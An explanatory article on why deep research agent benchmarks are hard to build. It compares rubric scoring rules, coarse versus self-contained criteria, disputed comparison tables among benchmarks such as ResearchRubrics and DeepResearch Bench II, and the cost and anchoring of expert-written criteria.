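# Why deep research benchmarks with expert rubrics and real-world topics are hard to build

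## What deep research agents produce and how rubrics score it

A deep research agent is an AI system that takes a request in ordinary language, plans a search, reads many web sources and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in February 2025. Its *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes an agent that spends 5 to 30 minutes on a request and draws on hundreds of online sources, whether the user wants an analysis of competing streaming platforms or advice on a commuter bike. Google, Perplexity and Elicit offer similar products, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to AI tools for researchers. Developers measure the quality of the reports with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 score reports against lists of requirements from human experts. These lists are hard to get right,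 and much of the difficulty comes from the kind of reports these agents produce.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) divides a deep research agent's work into five kinds of action: plan, search, read, analyse and synthesise. The agent keeps a running state, which holds its current plan, the evidence so far and its own notes. At each step it chooses an action based on that state and adds the result to it. A search adds pages from outside, while an analysis adds text the agent wrote itself. After the last step, the agent writes the report from what the state contains. Some systems split this work among several agents. In LongCat-DeepResearch (Liu, 2026, *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*), planning agents explore sources and settle on a research plan, other agents investigate and draft one section each in parallel, and a review of the assembled report then identifies passages to revise.

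*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the output of deep research agents at 5,000 to more than 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), 10 to 100 times the length of an ordinary chatbot reply.

### Why a report needs a different kind of marking

An easier way to test an agent that browses is to ask it for a single fact. BrowseComp, which Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions of this kind. According to *LakeQA* (2026), each question writer chose a known fact as the answer, then added conditions until only that fact satisfied them all. The writers then checked that a handful of simple searches did not reveal the answer and that the strongest models of the time failed to find it. If another person could find it within ten minutes, the writer made the question harder. A typical question, which *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reproduces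 in part, asks for the name of a learning institution from clues such as a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003.

These questions are hard to answer but easy to mark. *LiveBrowseComp* describes a test in which people had to work on a question for at least two hours before giving up, and they solved 30%. Marking an answer only requires comparing a short phrase with the reference, and nobody disputes whether the two match. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) also points out that the answer, once found, needs no further working out. Agents have since nearly saturated the benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 91.5% for that model and 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Part of such a score may reflect memory, since one model in the *LiveBrowseComp* experiments answered 44.5% of the questions correctly within four attempts and without search tools.

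A report can't be checked against a short reference answer. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the fact-finding agent and the report-writing agent the same minimal tools (search the web, fetch a page, stop) and distinguish them by what each has to deliver. A fact-finder returns an answer with its evidence. A report-writer has to reconcile a pool of sources, and Yu and colleagues hold that a good report must be grounded in those sources, consistent across them and complete with respect to the request. They also list failures that have no counterpart in a short answer, since the agent may overlook a contradiction between two sources, fill a gap with content that no source supports, or drift away from what the user wanted. Because a report can fail in any of these ways in one section and be excellent in the next,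 it makes little sense to grade the whole report as correct or incorrect.

Two good reports on the same question may also share very little. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *From Simple QA to Deep Research* that deep research questions have more than one acceptable answer and more than one route to an answer, so an evaluator has to check correctness without requiring every report to resemble one model text. Some benchmarks rank reports against one another, but Wang and colleagues object that an agent's score then depends on which rivals took part and doesn't measure the quality of any single report. Another method is to measure how far a report overlaps with a reference report, which Sharma and colleagues reject as too simplistic. A list of requirements is a compromise that leaves the agent free to choose its wording, order and sources, but specifies certain things that a good report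 on the question has to contain or avoid.

### Criterion, rubric and judge

Researchers call these lists rubrics, but they use the word inconsistently. In *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026), a rubric is a single requirement, so the benchmark has 9,430 rubrics for 132 tasks. Sharma and colleagues use the word both for the whole list that comes with each question (the "detailed rubric") and for the single requirements, of which they count more than 2,500 across about a hundred questions. Wang and colleagues use it for something in between, a group of checkpoints that belong to one step of the research, and their average task has about 21 rubrics and 105 checkpoints. Comparisons of "rubrics per task" across papers can therefore be wrong by a factor of five if they ignore these differences.

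*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the clearest definition of a *rubric*, as the set of criteria for a given prompt. Here the prompt is a research task, and a *criterion* is one requirement that a report either meets or does not meet. By this definition, DeepResearch Bench II has 132 rubrics, and what Wang and colleagues call checkpoints are criteria.

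The *judge* reads a report and decides whether it meets each criterion in the rubric. People do this in small studies, but running one agent through DeepResearch Bench II once requires 9,430 verdicts, and benchmark builders hope that others will test many agents. The judge is therefore nearly always a language model, and the benchmark can't measure differences between reports that this model fails to detect.

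### Turning verdicts into a score

The simpler of the two common scoring rules takes the share of criteria met:

score = number of criteria met ÷ number of criteria in the rubric

Li and colleagues use this rule. Every criterion counts the same and every verdict is yes or no.

Sharma and colleagues use a weighted sum with penalties. Each criterion *i* has a weight *wᵢ* between −5 and +5, and the judge returns a verdict *mᵢ*, which is 1 if the report satisfies the criterion, 0.5 if it does so partly and 0 if it does not. The score is

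S = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) ÷ (sum of the positive weights only)

Criteria with weights of 4 or 5 describe things a report must have, and those with lower positive weights describe things that improve it. Negative criteria describe faults, and a report loses points for each one it contains. The divisor includes only the positive weights, so a report that satisfies every positive criterion and has none of the listed faults scores 100%.

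In an invented task, a town asks whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The rubric has five criteria, the last of them negative, and two agents submit reports.

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the lifetime costs of the two kinds of bus | +5 | met | met |
| Recommends one of the two | +4 | met | met |
| Estimates how much range electric buses lose in winter | +3 | not met | met |
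| Sets out the costs in a table | +1 | not met | met |
| Recommends a bus that its maker no longer produces | −5 | not met | met |

The positive weights add up to 13. Report A earns 5 + 4 = 9 points and scores 9/13, or 69%. Report B earns all 13 points, loses 5 for the discontinued bus and scores 8/13, or 62%. The share rule doesn't subtract points, so the last criterion has to be reworded as "does not recommend a bus that its maker no longer produces". Report A then meets three of the five criteria (60%) and report B meets four (80%). The two rules therefore rank the reports in opposite orders, using the same verdicts. Which ranking is right depends on how serious an error it is to recommend a bus the town cannot buy, and whoever sets the weights has to decide that.

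A weighted score can be negative. A report that only recommended the discontinued bus would get −5/13, or −38%. Half credit also raises scores. If report A mentioned the winter problem without an estimate and the judge gave it half the points, its score would rise from 69% to 81%. When Sharma and colleagues scored real reports without half credit, the average for Google's agent fell from 67.7% to 61.5%.

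Some benchmarks mix scoring rules. Wang and colleagues score each research step by the share of its checkpoints met, then give more weight to steps that support more of the later conclusions.

Under any of these rules, a score depends on the rubric used. Liu reports that LongCat-DeepResearch scored 51.35 on DeepResearch Bench II and 79.83 on ResearchRubrics in September 2026. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks, criteria and arithmetic, so the gap doesn't show that the system writes better reports for ResearchRubrics. The scores also cover only what is in the rubric, so an agent can invent a statistic on a point that no criterion covers without changing its score.

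### Four things that builders want

Li and colleagues compare benchmarks on four properties, and these make a fair list of what a builder would like to have.

The tasks should be on real-world topics, meaning the kinds of questions people actually ask these agents. BrowseComp's tasks don't meet this standard, by design. For example, one asks for a school to be identified from two dates, which hardly anyone needs to do. The first DeepResearch Bench (2025) took its mix of topics from real user queries and had experts write tasks to fit that mix. ResearchRubrics took its task ideas from user forums, question-and-answer sites and brainstorming.

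The criteria should come from human experts, because criteria from a language model may reflect the model's standards for a good report, which may differ from a specialist's. The meaning of "expert" varies between papers, though. Sharma and colleagues use it for people with a strong background in science or engineering who are good at designing tasks and work in areas familiar to them, and explicitly do not mean specialists in the subject of each question. Li and colleagues derive the criteria from reports published by specialists, and people with expertise in the field then revise those criteria.

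Each task should have many criteria, because they show in more detail where a report falls short and reduce the effect of any one mistaken verdict on the score. Under the share rule, one mistaken verdict moves the score by 10 points if the rubric has ten criteria, but by about 1.4 points if it has seventy. The number of criteria is only meaningful if they are of similar size, since splitting one requirement into three triples the number and may add no information.

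The last property, which the comparison by Li and colleagues labels "Verifiable by LLM Internal Knowledge", is the easiest to misread. A tick must mean that the judge needs no knowledge of the subject beyond what it is given, not that it can check the criteria from what it remembers from training. Ticks go to BrowseComp and similar tests, where the judge has the reference answer, and to DeepResearch Bench II, where each criterion is supposed to spell out what the report should say. ResearchRubrics gets a cross because, according to Li and colleagues, a judge usually needs specific knowledge of its own to apply the criteria correctly. They also write that a model's internal knowledge inherently cannot verify deep research tasks, so the tick for their own benchmark would contradict this if the heading were taken literally.

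### Coarse and self-contained criteria

Li and colleagues show what goes wrong without this property by quoting a criterion from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark for conversations about health: "Briefly describes common causes of muscle weakness in infants." Suppose an agent writes that the common causes are teething and too many hours in a car seat. The judge finds a passage that describes causes and marks the criterion as met. Rejecting the answer would require medical knowledge that the criterion doesn't provide.

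Now suppose the criterion states a cause that the report has to name. An invented example is "Names spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease of the nerve cells that control movement, as a cause of muscle weakness in infants." The judge can read the report about teething, see that it doesn't name the disease, and mark the criterion as not met without knowing anything about infants.

A criterion is *coarse* if it names a topic without stating the expected content, like the one from HealthBench, and *self-contained* if it states that content. The medical example may understate the problem with coarse criteria, because language models know a lot about medicine and a strong judge would probably catch the claim about teething. Li and colleagues accept that a judge can have the relevant knowledge in fields such as healthcare and programming. Deep research questions often depend on more specific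 information, such as a figure from a recent market report or the finding of one study. For their own benchmark, Li and colleagues ruled out criteria like "gave reasons for labor loss" and required ones like "stated that labor loss in small cities is due to job-structure mismatch". A report that blames the loss on house prices would meet the first criterion but not the second. General knowledge would be little help to a judge using the first, because house prices are a plausible reason.

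Coarse criteria give some evidence of an agent's planning and organisation, because a report that meets one shows that the agent knew the point belonged in the answer. But they cannot show whether the agent found the truth, and people want research agents mainly to find things out.

Self-contained criteria also have weaknesses. A report that names spinal muscular atrophy but wrongly adds teething passes, because the criterion checks only for the right content. A report that leaves out spinal muscular atrophy but names infant botulism, which is also a real cause, fails, although it deserves to pass and would have passed the coarse version. Self-contained criteria rely on the author's knowledge where coarse ones rely on the judge's, so if the author was mistaken, or the facts have changed since, the judge will mark correct reports down. Li and colleagues guard against changing facts by stating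 in the task which period the report should cover.

That is why the four properties might be hard to achieve together. An author has to find the answer before writing a self-contained criterion. For the questions people really ask, this may take an expert hours of research, and each added criterion takes more work. Getting answers from published expert reports or language models takes less work, but the reports exist only for questions that experts have already chosen to study, and criteria from a model don't come from an expert.

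## How the benchmarks' own comparison tables rate one another

Papers that introduce a benchmark usually include a table that uses ticks and crosses to show which properties it and earlier benchmarks have. The builders choose the properties, the earlier benchmarks and the marks, and their own benchmark nearly always comes out best, so a single table proves little. But several teams have rated the same benchmarks, and they often disagree, mostly because they use the terms "expert" and "real-world" differently.

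### The table in DeepResearch Bench II

Li and colleagues rate ten benchmarks, including their own, on the four properties that builders want. The others include *ResearcherBench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which tests deep research agents on 65 questions from the frontier of AI research, and *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), in which agents fill in large tables of facts. One such table lists the date and venue of every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025 and has 533 rows.

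| Benchmarks | Real-world topics | Criteria from human experts | Judge needs no subject knowledge of its own | Criteria per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, xbench, Deep Research Bench, WideSearch | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| DeepResearch Bench, DeepResearch-ReportEval, LiveResearchBench | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 10–25 |
| ResearcherBench | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 14 |
| ResearchRubrics | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 26 |
| DeepResearch Bench II | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 71 |

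(Deep Research Bench, with a space, is a test with fixed answers and a different benchmark from DeepResearch Bench.)

According to these marks, every earlier benchmark lacks something. The tests in the top row have reference answers that any judge can apply, but their topics are artificial. The three in the next row have natural topics, but a language model defines the criteria and people only review them or check the final scores. People write the criteria in ResearcherBench and ResearchRubrics, but Li and colleagues consider those criteria too coarse.

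Two of the crosses seem inconsistent with the papers they refer to, and one of these is the cross for WideSearch under real-world topics. Wong and colleagues started from real user queries about finance, education, healthcare and entertainment, which annotators then made precise. One of their examples asks for the minimum grades that Ivy League and leading Australian universities require for a master's in civil engineering, which a student might well want to know. The cross is right for BrowseComp, and WideSearch seems to have it only because the two share a row.

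ResearcherBench has its own row, so grouping can't explain its cross. Xu and colleagues collected several hundred questions that working researchers had raised in laboratory discussions, scientific forums and interviews with leading AI researchers, and kept the best 65. Li and colleagues give no reason for the cross, but the most likely one is the benchmark's narrow range, since every question is about AI. Sharma and colleagues also mark ResearcherBench down for this, but in a column headed "non-technical domains", where the criticism is easier to understand.

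### Where other teams disagree

The table in ResearchRubrics, which compares it with 14 other benchmarks, favors its own benchmark less than most such tables do. One rival, ExpertLongBench, also gets every tick. Sharma and colleagues distinguish it from ResearchRubrics by its fewer criteria per task (16, compared with 26) and its reliance on existing reference texts, which restricts it to academic and professional requests. Another rival, Mind2Web 2, has 50 criteria per task, almost twice as many as ResearchRubrics. Li and colleagues left both rivals out of their own table.

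Three more papers included comparison tables in 2026. *DRACO* (2026), from the search company Perplexity, compares benchmarks on whether their tasks come from the use of a live product, whether people wrote the tasks, whether the topics go beyond specialist fields and whether experts designed the rubrics. *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares them on coverage of everyday life and work, real users' queries, expert-written criteria and coverage of both Chinese and English. In its table, only LifeSearch has all four. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares them on automated construction and four features of a scoring method that arranges criteria in a tree, and gives DeepResearch Bench, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics a cross on all five.

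Some columns describe a feature that only the table's builders had thought of or could provide. In DRACO's table, only DRACO has a tick for tasks from a live product, and few teams without such a product could earn one. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) has a column for "cognitive traps", which include mistakes planted in the documents an agent has to read, and again only its own benchmark has a tick. *DEER* (2025) adds columns for fact-checking claims and for interpretability. Such features may be worth having, but a cross in these columns often means only that the earlier team had a different aim.

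Disagreements over shared columns are more informative. The next table lists some of them, merging columns whose headings differ slightly but mean nearly the same thing.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Does ResearchRubrics have real-world tasks? | Li and colleagues | Wang, Jin and colleagues |
| Does WideSearch have real-world tasks? | Wang, Jin and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
| Do BrowseComp's criteria come from experts? | Li and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues; Wang, Jin and colleagues |
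| Do LiveResearchBench's criteria come from experts? | *DRACO* | Li and colleagues; Sharma and colleagues; Wang, Jin and colleagues |
| Does DeepResearch Bench cover everyday topics? | *DRACO* | Sharma and colleagues; Wang, Jin and colleagues |
| Does Mind2Web 2 cover everyday topics? | Sharma and colleagues | Wang, Jin and colleagues |

The disputes about everyday topics are the easiest to settle, because anyone can look at the tasks. Wang, Jin and colleagues give ResearchRubrics, DRACO and Mind2Web 2 a cross for "life and productivity". Yet general consumer research makes up about 11% of the tasks in ResearchRubrics, and business planning another 12%. DRACO has one category for shopping and another for personal assistance. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) describes the 130 tasks in Mind2Web 2 as daily life tasks. LifeSearch, meanwhile, includes academic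 and professional literature among its seven domains. The benchmarks differ in emphasis, which a tick or a cross can't show.

The tables disagree about BrowseComp only over what counts as a criterion. Li and colleagues give it a tick, presumably because people wrote its questions and reference answers. The ResearchRubrics column is for human-authored rubrics, and BrowseComp has no rubrics.

### Who counts as an expert

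Sharma and colleagues required their experts to have a background in science or engineering, but not to specialise in the subject of the question. *DRACO* used 26 practising professionals, including medical professionals, attorneys, financial analysts, software engineers and designers. LifeSearch used "trained expert annotators", and finance specialists helped with the criteria for financial tasks. Xu and colleagues used people with a master's degree, a doctorate or professional experience in AI, the subject of every question in ResearcherBench.

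Wang, Jin and colleagues give ResearchRubrics, DRACO and LifeSearch the same tick for "expert-written" criteria. A rubric on drug interactions would get that tick whether its writer was a pharmacist or an engineer who follows medical news. The difference matters most for self-contained criteria, because the judge will grade reports by whatever the writer got wrong about the pharmacology.

Asthana and colleagues give experts a different role, that of grading the reports. In their consulting benchmark, former consultants from the large strategy and accounting firms score each report on five scales from 0 to 3. Their comparison table has a column for expert grading, where ResearchRubrics gets no tick because it uses a language model as the grader. None of the other tables discussed here has such a column, although grading is the stage where expert knowledge would help most in catching false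 statements. Relying on expert graders limits the consulting benchmark to three agents and 70 tasks.

The tables also differ on how much of the work experts must do. Sharma and colleagues have the strictest rule for their own criteria, which people wrote and refined without any model seeding or generating them. They worry about anchoring, because a reviewer who starts from a model's list may correct individual items but is unlikely to notice what the list leaves out. They therefore don't give LiveResearchBench a tick for human-authored rubrics, since a model wrote its criteria and people only reviewed them. The DRACO table has a tick for the same benchmark under "expert rubrics". Both marks are defensible, because the first column is about who wrote the rubrics and the second is about whether experts helped design them.

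DeepResearch Bench II would fail the authorship test because a language model extracted its criteria from published reports before annotators and specialists revised them. Li and colleagues themselves raise the anchoring objection against DeepResearch Bench and LiveResearchBench. Their answer is that their model took its content from reports by specialists and did not have to invent its own standards. That protects the criteria against a model's ideas of a good report, but it gives less protection against a model's choice of which findings in a long report deserve a criterion. On that choice, the specialists who revised the list were as open to anchoring as any other reviewer.

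Other benchmarks would also lose their ticks under the strict rule. The professionals who drafted the DRACO rubrics worked with a model, going back and forth with it at least six times per rubric. For ResearcherBench, Xu and colleagues used a Claude model to extract key insights from discussion records and research papers, then had people turn these into criteria. Sharma and colleagues still mark ResearcherBench as human-authored, so they treat it more leniently than the rule for their own criteria would suggest.

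Huang and colleagues instead favor automated construction, because they think manually written criteria make it hard to extend a benchmark to new fields. Their table gives a tick for automated construction and gives DeepResearch Bench II a cross because people did too much of the work. DeepResearch Bench II therefore fails two definitions, one because it is too automated and the other because it is not automated enough. Such distinctions tend to disappear once a benchmark is in use. For example, Mercor's leaderboard page for DeepResearch Bench II describes its criteria simply as "expert-written".

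### What counts as real-world

"Real-world" has at least three meanings in these papers. The weakest is that somebody might plausibly type the prompt. ResearchRubrics meets this standard, and its tasks from user forums are closer to real use than those from brainstorming.

A benchmark can also match the distribution of topics in real use, even if nobody asked those exact questions. DeepResearch Bench does this with 100 tasks across 22 fields. DeepResearch Bench II is less directly based on what users ask. Li and colleagues started with the tasks in the first DeepResearch Bench, searched for published reports on the same or similar questions, and made new tasks from those reports. The topics still resemble what users ask about, but each question is one that a specialist had already decided to write about at length.

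In the strongest sense, a "real-user query" is a logged request that somebody put to a system because they wanted the answer. DRACO and WideSearch both start from such requests. Wang, Jin and colleagues tick both for "real-user query" and give ResearchRubrics a cross, which is consistent with this meaning. But they also tick LifeSearch, which started from requests written by hired crowd workers. People paid to write requests may produce very realistic ones, but so may people in a brainstorming session, so if ResearchRubrics fails this test, LifeSearch should fail it too.

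Benchmark builders also change logged requests before using them. Wong and colleagues found that raw queries were often vague or ambiguous, and their annotators restructured them. They also threw out any task that a person could finish in under ten minutes or with fewer than ten web pages. For DRACO, a model removed personal details, and a further step added context such as the user's profession and widened the scope, so that a question about one company's executive pay could become a comparison of three companies. These changes make sense because several experts have to be able to agree on what a good answer contains. But they mean that even a task that is "real-world" in the strongest sense only began as a user's request, and the agent receives a version that no user typed.

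### Which ticks survive

The table below shows, for six benchmarks, whether somebody asked the original question for their own purposes before any benchmark builder was involved, whether specialists in the task's subject wrote or revised the criteria, and who produced their first draft.

| Benchmark | Somebody really asked | Subject specialists wrote or revised the criteria | First draft of the criteria |
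|---|---|---|---|
| ResearcherBench | yes | yes | people, from a model's notes |
| ResearchRubrics | some tasks | not required | people |
| DRACO | yes, before rewriting | yes | people, with a model's help |
| LifeSearch | no | for financial tasks | people |
| DeepResearch Bench | no | no | a model |
| DeepResearch Bench II | no | yes | a model, from specialists' reports |

No benchmark has the best entry in every column. ResearcherBench has only one tick in the table by Li and colleagues, but it does surprisingly well, since its questions are authentic and its criteria come from people who know the subject. It could manage both because it stays within AI, its builders' own field, where they can easily find colleagues to supply questions and judge answers. To do the same for 22 fields, a team would need such colleagues in each. ResearcherBench is also small. Its criteria focus more on conceptual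 understanding than on recall of facts, so the cross for criteria that require knowledge from the judge looks fair.

The same cross needs a more careful reading for ResearchRubrics. One of its published examples asks whether social media has done society more good than harm. One criterion for this task requires the report to identify at least five areas of society and gives five examples, which any judge can check. Another deducts points for sweeping statements about mental health without citations, which a judge can spot without training in psychology. But a judge without that training can't catch a false claim about mental health that comes with a citation, and this is the weakness that Li and colleagues have in mind.

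The tick that DeepResearch Bench II gives itself in that column is the best justified, because it requires every criterion to be self-contained. But this no longer distinguishes it from other benchmarks. Wang, Jin and colleagues also require criteria that a judge can apply without browsing, and about 40% of the criteria in LifeSearch name a specific number, event or document. In DRACO, roughly half of the 39 criteria per task check factual claims the report must get right.

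DeepResearch Bench II's figure of 71 criteria per task is calculated correctly, but whether it is an advantage depends on what the criteria contain. DRBench Pro has 44,102 criteria for 144 tasks, or about 306 each, which is more than four times as many, but a model generated all of them from links between Wikipedia articles. The other two ticks for DeepResearch Bench II are accurate only in a narrower sense. Its mix of topics follows what users ask about, though its questions do not come from users, and its criteria are drawn from specialists' work but were not written by specialists.

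## Construction records: criteria written by hand for each question

The most direct way to get criteria from people is to pay them to write a list for each question. ResearchRubrics did this for 101 questions. Sharma and colleagues had three people work on each question in turn. The first proposed a prompt and a set of criteria. The second commented on both and sent them back until satisfied. The third reviewed the result independently and made the final changes. None of the criteria started as model-generated text. The process produced 2,593 criteria, with 20 to 43 per question.

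The paper illustrates the process with its question about whether social media has done more good than harm. In the first draft, a criterion worth one point reads, "Did it talk about different stuff like politics?" The final version requires at least five areas of society, with examples, and is worth five points. Sharma and colleagues may have made up the clumsy first draft for illustration, but the example shows that they wanted reviewers to make each criterion precise and choose its weight carefully.

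### What the work cost

Sharma and colleagues report more than 2,800 hours of human labor. Two divisions turn this into a price:

2,800 hours ÷ 101 tasks ≈ 28 hours per task

2,800 hours ÷ 2,593 criteria ≈ 65 minutes per criterion

The figure of 65 minutes per criterion includes time spent inventing and revising the prompts and two rounds of review, but it gives a rough idea of how long a larger rubric would take. At the same rate, the 9,430 criteria of DeepResearch Bench II would take more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. The actual time would be lower, since a team settles each prompt only once however many criteria follow, but the estimate helps explain why a builder who wants 70 criteria per task looks for a way to avoid writing them all by hand.

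### Six kinds of criterion

Sharma and colleagues sort their criteria into six kinds. The examples below are theirs, slightly shortened.

| Kind | Share of all criteria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit requirements | 39.4% | An explanation of a medical treatment mentions side effects or costs, although the user did not ask |
| Explicit requirements | 27.7% | A comparison of two options covers the relevant traits and recommends one, as the user asked |
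| Synthesis of information | 15.8% | A summary of several studies identifies trends across them |
| Communication quality | 7.8% | A blog post for a general audience avoids jargon |
| Instruction following | 5.8% | A summary leaves out a topic that the user excluded |
| Use of references | 3.5% | A summary of recent findings cites the key papers and links its claims to them |

Implicit requirements, the largest group, depend most on who writes them. Anybody can find the explicit requirements in the prompt, but an implicit requirement is something a well-informed person would expect to find in the answer, so the writer has to be well informed. ResearchRubrics used writers who chose subjects familiar to them but did not have to be specialists. Someone who knows medicine as an interested outsider will think of side effects, but may not think of a test that a doctor would order before starting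 the treatment.

According to the paper, the smallest group, criteria on references, checks among other things whether the cited sources support the claims. But the judge's instructions tell it to rely only on what is in the report. The judge can check that a claim has a citation, but it has no way to open the source.

### Weights and penalties

The weights follow a six-level scale. A report that fails a criterion weighted +4 or +5 counts as fundamentally flawed, and a weight of −4 or −5 marks an error severe enough to make the report harmful or invalidate its reasoning. Sharma and colleagues call criteria weighted 4 or 5, whether positive or negative, mandatory and the rest optional.

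A report that fails a "mandatory" criterion loses only that criterion's points, so it can still score well. In a hypothetical rubric with 26 positively weighted criteria and an average weight of 3, the maximum score is 78. A report that misses one mandatory criterion worth 5 points and meets all the others scores 73/78, or 94%, even though it is fundamentally flawed by the scale's own definition.

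Weights can also be wrong. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined expert-written rubrics from two other benchmarks, GDPval (professional office work) and Terminal-Bench (tasks on a computer's command line). A panel of five expert personas, all played by a language model, voted on whether each criterion was essential. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the weights ran backwards, with more points for the criteria that the panel considered less essential. That is a worrying share, but it shows that the experts' weights conflict with a model's judgments of importance, not necessarily that the experts are mistaken.

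Penalties cover only the faults that a writer foresaw. ResearchRubrics penalizes likely pitfalls such as false statements and digressions.

### Does a model's draft anchor the people who review it?

Sharma and colleagues had people write all 2,593 criteria by hand. A model could have drafted them in an afternoon for people to correct, but the team decided against this because people who start from a model's list may anchor on it and not notice what it leaves out.

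The worry is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. A test would have one group write criteria from scratch and another correct a model's draft for the same questions, then compare both lists with what specialists in the subject consider essential. In the paper's closest experiment, a model expanded and reworded finished human criteria, after which human and model judges agreed much less often. That is a good reason not to let a model make the final edits to a criterion, but it isn't evidence about people who edit a model's work.

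Some indirect evidence comes from *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), which studies models that grade answers from 0 to 5. In one condition the judge sees the task, the answer and the rubric, and in another it also sees a score from an earlier round, which the experimenters drew at random from below the pass mark of 4. The paper concludes that earlier scores compromise the judge's independence. However, a number is a much simpler anchor than a list of criteria, and human reviewers may behave differently from models.

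Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *RubricCraft* that it is nearly impossible to spot the gaps in a rubric without looking at attempted answers. In their invented example, a user wants a column of totals added to a spreadsheet. The rubric requires the column, the right numbers and no changes to other sheets, and it looks complete. Then one attempt enters formulas and another pastes in fixed numbers, which won't update when somebody edits the sheet. Both get full marks, because nobody thought of this difference before comparing the two attempts.

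Experiments by Hasanbeig and colleagues support this. A model wrote rubrics for real spreadsheet tasks, and a check against a single attempt approved most of them. When the researchers checked the rubrics against attempts from three different models, they changed 20 that the first check had approved. Reviewing agents audited 19 of these changes and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 harmful and 4 neutral. The agents also found that the benchmark's human-written reference solution was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks.

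To test whether inspection can find defects, Aich and colleagues planted one of eight kinds in rubrics written by human experts. They then asked a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, to name the defect or report that the rubric was sound. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. Human reviewers might do better, but the result gives little support for judging a rubric just by reading it.

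This evidence supports half of the anchoring argument, that reviewers will probably leave many of a draft's gaps in place because gaps are hard to see. But that is as true of a person's draft as of a model's, so writing the criteria by hand only changes whose draft reviewers are anchored to. In ResearchRubrics, two of the three people on each task were reviewing somebody else's list. In the social media example, the wording and weights change a great deal between the first draft and the last, but the subjects of the three criteria shown (areas of society, regulation, unsupported claims about mental health) stay the same.

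A better reason to prefer the human anchor, which Sharma and colleagues only touch on when they warn of circularity, is that different people forget different things. A single model that drafts all the rubrics is likely to leave out the same sort of thing each time, and an agent built on a similar model may leave it out of its reports too. The benchmark would then be least able to detect its agents' most common faults. If this is right, using several models or several human writers would help more than banning models.

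A builder can also have experts write the criteria before a model edits them. For *ICBCBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial research reports, financial experts draft the criteria, GPT-5.4 refines them, and at least three further experts review them before the organisers finalise them. The specialists therefore decide what the criteria cover, and the model changes only the wording. The experiment with reworded criteria suggests that even changes in wording need care.

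### Why many handwritten criteria stay coarse

Criteria written by people may not be self-contained. Three published criteria from ResearchRubrics show how much what a judge has to do can vary within one benchmark.

One task in the data that Sharma and colleagues released asks for a plan for Independence Day 2025 in Washington, with all the planned activities. One criterion, worth 5 points, requires the plan to start by 9 a.m. and run until at least 10 p.m., which a judge can check just by reading the timetable.

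Another criterion for the same task deducts 4 points for events from other years, such as a parade route from 2023 or a cancellation from 2020. The judge can apply this easily if the report dates its information correctly. But if an agent finds the 2024 concert programme and puts it under the heading "July 4, 2025", the judge can't detect the error without knowing the 2025 programme. The writer of the criterion could have looked up that programme and put the right times in the rubric, so that the judge could catch the error.

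The third criterion, worth 3 points on the social media question, requires the report to highlight "policy or regulatory responses to social media's effects" in at least one area. It lists four American laws as examples. One, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, broadly protects websites from liability for what their users post. A report that says Section 230 makes websites liable for those posts is wrong, but it has still highlighted a law from the list. Whether it passes depends on what the judge knows about American law. Because the list is open-ended, the result also depends on the judge's knowledge when a report cites a law from another country or one that doesn't exist.

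A specialist might also dispute the list. Section 230 dates from 1996 and COPPA, a children's privacy law also among the examples, from 1998, years before the large social networks existed. Both regulate social media today, but it's a stretch to call them responses to its effects. The writer's knowledge matters here because the judge's instructions describe such examples as correct answers. Under the same instructions, the lists are not exhaustive and the judge should make its own "final judgment about what qualifies as correct", so the design also openly relies on the judge's knowledge.

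Sharma and colleagues asked their writers to list what an ideal response should include and which errors it should avoid, and deliberately did not use a reference answer. Criteria written this way may not be self-contained, because a writer can draft them from general knowledge of the subject without first doing the research that a self-contained criterion needs.

People in the field know this rule. Outlier's *How to write rubrics that teach AI to think*, a guide from a platform for contract work on AI training, tells writers to put everything a grader needs into the criterion. Its bad example requires an answer to name a winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics, and its good example adds the three winners' names. Adding the names takes seconds because one search finds them. For a question that takes an agent half an hour, a person may need days to find the answer that belongs in the criterion.

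Models seem to write better rubrics when they know the answer. In the spreadsheet experiments, rubrics that a model wrote from only the task and the original file passed 42.6% of the wrong solutions. When the model could also see how the correct file differed from the original, its rubrics passed 29.5%. The model also had better instructions in the second case, and its rubrics went through a round of checking, so Hasanbeig and colleagues attribute the improvement to the whole procedure, not just the answer. But repairing the rubrics after a single attempt did not change the grading, so the answer and the instructions are the likely causes.

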